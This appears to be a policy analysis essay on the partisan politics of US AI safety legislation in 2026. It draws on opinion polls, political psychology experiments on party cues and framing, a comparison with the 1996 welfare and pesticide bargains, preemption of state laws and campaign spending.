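Most Republican voters want more regulation of AI than their party's leaders do. The results below come from different pollsters, and the answers depend a good deal on the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question in early summer and again in late July. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys of about 1,300 adults, most of whom took part in both. *Trump and AI*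 (2026) is an online poll of 1,007 likely voters by an unnamed pollster, so it deserves less weight.

| View | Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, late July | 68% | 56% |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, 24–28 September | 76% | 54% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 77% | 53% |
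| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 80% | 73% |

The gap between the parties over the speed of AI seems to have grown since the spring, although part of the change may come from comparing different polls. Support for regulation has not split in the same way. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of Republicans who wanted more regulation rose slightly, and only 9% said the government had done too much.

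In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which had the most direct question about safety rules, 86% of adults said companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% said they should not. Claims Journal reports that 81% would put safety before innovation and 69% think it is important to stay ahead of China. People can easily hold both views when they aren't asked to choose between them.

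Two polls show how much that choice matters. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and a rapid one to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful one. In September 2026, a Politico poll asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. The public was split, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Politico's question explicitly presented falling behind as a possible result of slowing down, and opponents of a safety law will describe it the same way.

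The polls also suggest that innovation appeals about equally to both parties. AP-NORC found that about half of adults, with similar shares in each party, wanted the government to make technological innovation a high priority in its approach to AI. Republicans stood out for wanting economic growth and competition with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Keeping AI under human control had more support than any of these goals, at about eight in ten adults, with little difference between the parties. A sponsor who wants Republican voters would do better to promise human control than to call the bill pro-innovation.

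The states' rights argument worked well on Republican officials but matters less to the party's voters. In the first Annenberg survey, 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, and only 15% preferred the states. But *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety, found that only 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI. A federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further fits both findings.

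September's polls are also a rough test of Trump's influence. He posted his "hoax" remarks on 14 September. Interviews for *Trump and AI* began the next day, and 73% of Republicans still chose safety while 18% chose innovation. Although 77% approved of his work as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were unsure. Ten days later, a small majority of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. Many Republicans may not have seen the posts, and opinions could still change if he keeps repeating them.

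In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, which fits the earlier evidence that neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. But Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a clear Democratic advantage in the same month.

### What party labels do to a bill

Polls usually ask about a rule without saying who proposed it, but every bill in Congress has a sponsor. Psychologists have tested how much knowing who proposed a rule changes people's judgement of it.

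In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen gave liberal and conservative students reports about a proposed welfare programme. One version paid about $800 a month to a family with one child and added generous benefits for up to eight years. The other paid $250 and stopped after 18 months. When the report did not mention the parties, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the strict one. When it said which party in Congress supported the programme, the students followed their own party, even if that meant conservatives backing the generous version or liberals backing the strict one. The students thought the details had persuaded them and that party loyalty influenced other people more.

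Cohen's subjects were small groups of students, and he told them that nearly a whole party had taken sides, a much stronger signal than one sponsor's name. Later experiments with broader samples found weaker effects. In 2011 the political scientist John Bullock gave people plenty of detail about a health care proposal and found that the details affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did. Most voters will never read that much about an AI bill, but Bullock's result suggests that a concrete requirement, such as an outside safety test, can keep some of its support.

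Support for a policy also depends on which politician endorses it. Stephen Nicholson found in 2012 that an endorsement by the other party's leader turned people against a policy, while an endorsement by their own leader did little to attract them. A party's name alone had less effect than a well-known politician's endorsement. But in a 2017 survey of about 1,300 people by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, Republicans became more likely to support a policy when they read that Trump backed it, whether the policy was liberal or conservative.

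Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) ran the most useful experiment for an AI bill, because they tested arguments and party leaders together. They showed 4,531 Americans persuasive messages on 24 issues, sometimes adding that the leader of the reader's own party, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's view often changed people's opinions more than the message did, but the message worked about as well whether or not readers were told that their leader disagreed.

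Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of Republicans would support a testing requirement if they knew nothing about its sponsor. A good argument adds 3 points, and a famous Democratic sponsor takes away 8. If Tappin and colleagues' findings hold, support would be 50 + 3 − 8 = 45%, compared with 42% without the argument. If Cohen's hold, the argument would add almost nothing once people knew the parties' positions. In both cases the argument cannot make up for the sponsor, and replacing the famous Democrat with an obscure one might raise support more than any label would.

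### Do arguments from the other side's values work?

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer have studied moral reframing, in which people argue for a policy from their opponents' values. In a 2013 experiment, conservatives who read that pollution contaminates people's bodies and the purity of nature expressed environmental views much like those of liberals. An ordinary message about the harm of pollution did not have this effect. A 2015 paper extended the method to same-sex marriage, health insurance and military spending, and also found that people seldom think to argue this way without help.

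Later work supports the basic idea but leaves the size of the effect in doubt. In two experiments with 4,138 people, Jan Voelkel and Willer found that a fictional candidate with a progressive economic programme gained support among conservatives and moderates by talking about patriotism and family. But a climate experiment published in 2024 tested eleven messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including one that appealed to loyalty, authority and purity. None raised average support for climate policy by more than about three percentage points. That average covers all participants, so it may hide a larger effect on conservatives, and the study was not a direct replication.

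In a 2022 study, Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues showed Americans messages against hiring algorithms and crime surveillance systems. Moral arguments and non-moral ones, such as cost, both persuaded people, but those who read the moral messages became less willing to compromise. Religious or patriotic arguments against uncontrolled AI might therefore win conservative voters but make it harder for their representatives to accept a deal. Arguments about cost or innovation seem to leave more room for bargaining.

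Experiments about AI have mostly measured people's fears rather than their support for bills. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms such as bias or false information. This suggests that safety advocates can raise larger dangers without taking attention away from child safety or jobs, which would help them build a coalition. The experiment did not test whether the extra worry would change anyone's opinion of a safety law identified with a party.

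Evidence from legislators also suggests that labels have limited power. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The survey's response rate was about 2%, so its results are only suggestive. They found that early AI laws won bipartisan support when sponsors relied on nonpartisan experts and kept AI away from subjects the parties already fought over. Agreement narrowed as lobbying became more organised and proposals moved from study groups and mild requirements to stronger regulation. A legislator who supports "responsible AI" may oppose a power to block releases, however the sponsor describes it.

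When a Democratic sponsor calls a safety bill pro-innovation, Republicans therefore respond to both the label and the sponsor's party, and the party usually matters more. This is especially a problem for the MONITOR Act, because Adam Schiff led the first impeachment case against Trump and most Republican voters know his name. Celeste Maloy's name on the SAFE AI Act probably helps that bill more among Republicans than any adjective in its title, and she explained her support partly by the room it leaves for Utah. If Trump endorsed a bill, many of his voters would probably follow him, as they did on liberal policies in the 2017 experiment. But to get his endorsement, the bill would have to leave him enough of the discretion he already has.

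## Where does the comparison with 1996 break down?

In 1996 a president with a veto bargained over an issue on which most voters already agreed with the other party. AI safety advocates have no veto, and most voters already agree with them. These and three other differences limit how much advocates can learn from the laws of 1996, though some matter less than they first seem.

### Whose support would deregulatory language win?

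Clinton moved towards voters when he accepted work requirements and time limits. A sponsor who presents an AI safety law as deregulation moves away from them, since most people prefer candidates who want stricter AI rules. In an NBC News poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, 57% of registered voters thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite.

The language must therefore be aimed at someone else. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht describes the "tech right", the technology investors and executives allied with Trump, as a group that brought the administration expertise, business ties and campaign money but very few voters. In return it gained influence over subjects few voters follow, such as cryptocurrency. After a few well-publicised victories, the crypto industry's campaign fund, Fairshake, could frighten members of Congress because hardly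 any of their constituents cared how they voted on crypto. Leicht expected this method to work badly on AI once voters began to connect it with jobs, children and electricity prices.

The elections of November 2026 fit his prediction. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs (funds that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns) lost. But it was a bad year for Republicans generally, and many of these candidates might have lost anyway.

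The best defence of deregulatory language is that legislators, rather than voters, decide whether a bill passes. A safety law will probably need the support of 60 senators and the president, and some of them need a reason they can give to colleagues and donors who dislike regulation. Leicht, in *The Flood*, argues that the case for AI safety must exist "in all languages" for a bill to reach 60 votes. The 1996 pesticide law supports his argument, since each party could praise it in its own terms.

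This defence is sound, but it implies that sponsors should judge the language by the legislators it wins, not by polls. So far there is little evidence that it wins them, because the Republicans who joined the FRONTIER Act also got an override of state laws.

Public opinion also puts pressure on different politicians than it did in 1996. Clinton would have struggled to explain a third veto of welfare reform, but on AI the opponents of regulation are the ones who have to explain their position, so a Republican is better placed than a Democrat to triangulate. In an essay that Hashim and colleagues describe, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, argues that members of his party who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. This is close to the rule in *Power Plays*, except that a Republican is applying it to a worry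 that Democrats usually voice.

### Bargaining without a veto

Clinton's vetoes saved the Medicaid guarantee, but safety advocates hold no office and cannot veto a bill. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht noted that there were no "AI safety senators" and thought this helped explain why David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, attacked safety advocates more often than critics who disliked technology much more. Attacking people who worried about jobs or children would have started a fight inside the Republican Party, while attacking safety advocates carried no political risk.

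The same weakness would make safety clauses the easiest to cut late in a negotiation. The invented scores from the earlier discussion of preemption show how much could be lost. State laws alone scored 30 out of 100, the deal scored 45, and refusing the deal scored 40 for someone who saw a one-in-five chance of a better law. That comparison assumed that Congress would pass the deal as the advocates had endorsed it.

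Suppose negotiators might drop the safety rules but keep the override of state laws. This outcome scores 20 because it eliminates the state laws without replacing them.

1. The bill has to get through committee, the floor, and the final talks between the House and the Senate. Say the safety rules have an 80% chance of surviving each stage.
2. The chance that they survive all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%.
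3. If the bill passes, it is worth 0.51 × 45 + 0.49 × 20 = 33 on average, which is less than the 40 from refusing.
4. To be worth 40, the rules need a (40 − 20) ÷ (45 − 20) = 80% chance of surviving the whole process, or about 93% at each stage.

A deal that looks good when it is announced can therefore be a bad one to endorse that day. Advocates could ask for a clause that delays the override until the federal rules are in force, but negotiators could cut that clause too.

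Advocates can reply that other people's power to block bills has protected them quite well. Governors, attorneys general and a handful of Republican senators stopped the moratorium in 2025. Forty-one senators can block most bills, and from January 2027 Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor. By December 2026 none of the three serious frontier bills would override a stronger state law.

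But allies use their vetoes to protect what they care about. Governors who defend states' rights can stop a federal override of state laws, but they have no particular reason to insist that a federal bill keep its audits. The new Congress will also reverse the positions of 1996. The party that wants a law will control Congress, and a president who has so far resisted one will hold the veto. House Republicans got Clinton's signature by dropping their Medicaid plan. Democrats may have to drop whatever Trump won't sign, and he seems to dislike limits on his own discretion most. The lack of a veto is therefore a smaller problem for state laws than it was in 2025, but still a serious one for federal safety rules.

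### An issue that neither party owns

Clinton neutralised an issue on which Republicans had attacked Democrats for decades. Democrats have no such long-standing weakness on AI, since polls disagree about which party voters trust more on it. Opinions of AI itself also change quickly. Navigator Research found 42% of Americans favourable and 51% unfavourable one month, and 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable the next.

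A sponsor could answer that the Republican reputation to borrow is the one on regulation, which is old and settled. Voters also connect innovation with Trump, so there is a reputation to take over. In *Trump and AI*, 55% said that he put innovation ahead of safety and 13% said the reverse. Even Republicans chose innovation, by 42% to 28%.

About three-quarters of the same sample put safety first, so most voters don't share the priority they see in Trump. A Democrat who adopted his emphasis would be taking the less popular position, which Clinton took care not to do.

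This difference mostly helps safety advocates. As long as neither party owns the issue, legislators in either party can vote for a safety rule without appearing to give in to the other, as dozens of Republicans did in Illinois. Both parties are still competing for the issue. Alongside Moran's essay, Transformer published one by Lori Trahan arguing that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails that voters want. But if Egan is right about how parties come to own issues, a party that passed the first major AI law alone could begin to own this one, and the other party would then have more reason to oppose the next law. A sponsor who presents safety rules in the other party's language may speed this up by treating AI as an issue on which the parties have already taken sides.

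### Damage that Congress could not repair

Congress restored benefits to many legal immigrants within two years of the welfare law. The repair was incomplete and didn't make up for the months people had gone without benefits, but most of the people harmed could still be helped. If an override stopped a state from requiring the test that would have caught a dangerous model, and the model was then used in a biological attack, Congress could not repair the damage.

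Three years is also a long time in AI. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait before most of its measures take effect "very, very long". Hashim reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, might arrive in 2027. A three-year override that began in 2026 would still have been in force then.

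An example with invented numbers shows when an override does most of its harm. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5% in the first year and doubles each year as models improve, and that without the override, a state would pass a law after one year that halved the risk.

| Year | Risk with the override | Risk with the new state law | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
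| 3 | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| 4, if Congress extends the override | 4% | 2% | 2 points |

The fourth year adds more risk than the first three together. The exact sizes mean little, because a single state law that halved the risk would be remarkable, but later years add more risk than earlier ones whenever risk is rising. That makes the end date one of the most valuable parts of a deal. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act removed its end date in July.

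Bullock makes the strongest counter-argument, although he opposed the June draft. He reasons that if AI becomes dangerous within a few years, the federal government will have to do most of the serious regulating, because the states lack the staff, the money and the authority over national security. Nobody can build that capacity within months. Advocates who refuse a deal in 2026 and win a better law in 2028 will therefore start with an inexperienced regulator, and they can't recover the lost time.

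He is right, so the risk of permanent harm does not by itself favour refusing, but it does make it more important that someone can tighten the rules later without waiting for Congress. Anthropic's leaked draft bill did badly on this point. By Hashim's account, it would have overridden the state frontier laws without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, said that a bill that overrides state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". The June draft came much closer to this, because it included powers to write regulations and a three-year limit.

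Losing the existing state laws would matter less than losing future ones, since California's SB 53, for example, did not even require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The comparison with 1996 therefore fails most clearly for deals that are both broad and rigid, because a mistake in such a deal could last until it was too late to correct.

### When a borrowed reason limits the rule

A reason that sponsors give to win votes can later be turned against the law. The argument has four steps:

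1. Officials, judges and later legislators assess a rule partly by the purpose its sponsors gave for it.
2. If that purpose is innovation, evidence that the rule slows innovation is evidence that it is failing.
3. Licensing and limits on capabilities reduce risk by slowing or stopping some development.
4. So when these rules work as intended, opponents can call them failures by the sponsors' own standard.

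The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Congress could pass this power with the justification that Jay Obernolte gave for the FRONTIER Act in July. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he promised regulation that would keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation" and keep the United States the global leader. If CAISI then ordered a developer to hold back its next model for six months, the developer could object without denying that the model is risky. It could say that the order breaks the sponsors' promise not to undermine American innovation, and that its Chinese rivals face no such limit.

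Anthropic's draft shows how concern about a rule's burdens can become a legal test. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court that owed no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have had to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

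Suppose an order would cost the developer and its customers $500 million, and that leaving the model on sale carries a 2% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected cost of doing nothing is then $2 billion, four times the cost of the order. A judge who followed only the listed instructions would count the $500 million against the order and nothing in its favour. The court would still hear about the risk, because Commerce would have to show that the model was dangerous, but it would not have to weigh the two costs against each other. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's preemption language and suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the draft's other problems.

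Each of the first three steps is open to challenge. Judges generally follow a statute's operative words and consult its stated purpose mainly when those words are unclear. Republicans presented the 1996 pesticide law as regulatory reform, but its strict standard for residues has lasted thirty years because the standard is in the text. This challenge is strong for any rule that Congress writes out in full, but weaker for powers that depend on an official's judgement, such as deciding how fast capabilities may grow.

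Sponsors could also define innovation over a longer period and argue that a slower year is better than a disaster that sets the whole field back. That may well be true, but they would have to make the argument again for every delay. Each time, the developer could name a product it had not been allowed to sell, while the regulator could only describe an accident that had not happened. The Financial Services Authority faced much the same problem with the banks before 2007.

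The third step does not apply to most of the rules passed so far. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident hardly slows anyone down, so a sponsor can call those rules pro-innovation without much risk. The argument does hold for licensing and limits on capabilities. A sponsor who expects to need those later should give a reason that remains true even when the rules delay something. Keeping AI under human control is one such reason, and voters in both parties already support it.

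### What the allies would lose

Unlike the welfare bargain, which hurt people who had little say in it, an AI bargain could hurt groups that helped safety advocates win. When Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the June draft, he told Roll Call that states had already passed laws doing "far more" on child safety and consumer protection than the draft would. In *The Flood*, Leicht doubts that child safety groups or labour unions would ever accept preemption in return for narrow rules on AI safety.

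Tom Perriello, a former Democratic congressman writing from the campaign trail, compares AI preemption to NAFTA in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (2026), and that comparison ought to worry Democrats most. He sees a deep divide between how ordinary people and the powerful think about AI. NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, was another of Clinton's bargains. It passed the House in November 1993 with 132 Republican and 102 Democratic votes, over union objections that Clinton's side agreement on labour standards did little to ease. The parallel isn't exact, because NAFTA exposed particular industries to competition, while preemption would block protections that many workers don't yet have. But as with NAFTA, Democratic leaders would be asking their allies to give something up for a benefit those allies value less.

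The alliance is also fairly new. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (Arnold and Toner, August 2024) described a feud between people worried about catastrophes and people worried about harms AI was already causing, such as surveillance and poor conditions for data workers. The second group called the first group's fears hype that distracted from real victims, and the first dismissed present harms as trivial. Arnold and Toner proposed aims both groups could share, including outside audits, public tracking of incidents, more disclosure, clear liability and more expertise in government.

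The June draft would have strained that shared agenda by giving one camp the protections it wanted while taking some away from the other. The July bill's narrower override avoided most of this, so the harm to allies depends heavily on how the bill is drafted.

Some supporters of a trade see the alliance itself as the problem. In *A Coalition For The Future*, Leicht describes talk of a "grand bargain" at The Curve, a 2025 conference in Berkeley for people who work on frontier AI. Nearly everyone he met there would have accepted one if they could. He thought they were held back by distrust, partly left over from the fight over SB 1047, and by the hope of tricking the other side into a better deal. His account probably reflects that conference more than the wider politics. People who already agree that frontier models matter most will find the trade attractive, but the unions and parents' groups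 whose laws would be traded away have other priorities.

### Election money and would-be compromisers

Safety groups also made compromise riskier for politicians. Americans for Responsible Innovation's ads against Lori Trahan did not mention the June draft's safety rules. According to Leicht in *The Flood*, the ads connected preemption with civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thinks the draft would have failed anyway. He worries about the next politician who cares about AI safety, disagrees with the movement about something else, and sees what happened to Trahan.

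Democrats who compromise have some reason to fear their own voters too. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, asked 674 Democrats about a member of their party who backed a ban on state AI rules. After being told that Trump and some Republicans were behind the ban, 56% said they would be more likely to support a challenger in the next primary and 30% said less likely. The group opposes such bans, and naming Trump was bound to raise the 56% figure, though a real challenger would name him as well.

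The most expensive fight was in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, ran for the Democratic nomination. Public First, a network of pro-safety campaign funds that Anthropic has backed, spent heavily for him, and the industry's Leading the Future spent heavily against him. Leicht puts the spending in support of Bores at $19 million, but Bores lost to Micah Lasher, the early favourite. Leicht argues that the two networks tend to follow each other into the same races, and that a small amount of opposing money can cancel a large amount of support. He reports that congressional leaders have responded by encouraging members to take no position on AI. If so, the spending left fewer politicians available for any bargain.

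There is a good defence of these tactics. After the advertisements, Trahan and her colleagues narrowed the override, and by December her revised bill spared stronger state laws. The attack on Hugging Face and the new Illinois law also strengthened the case for these changes, so nobody can say how much the advertisements contributed. But the advertisements did not drive her away from the issue. Leicht admits some bias, since he liked the June draft. He also sets out the opposing view that Democrats will lead on technology regulation and that no Democrat can win against labour and child safety groups.

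Safety money also goes to Republicans. In July 2026 Public First Action began a $15 million project to build conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Leicht would like many more separate funds, so that a Republican who cares about national security could accept support without joining a coalition that includes the unions. Separate funds would make individual deals easier to reach, but they would also make it easier for one part of the movement to trade away laws that another part supports, and advocates who hold no veto depend on their allies to stop a bad deal.
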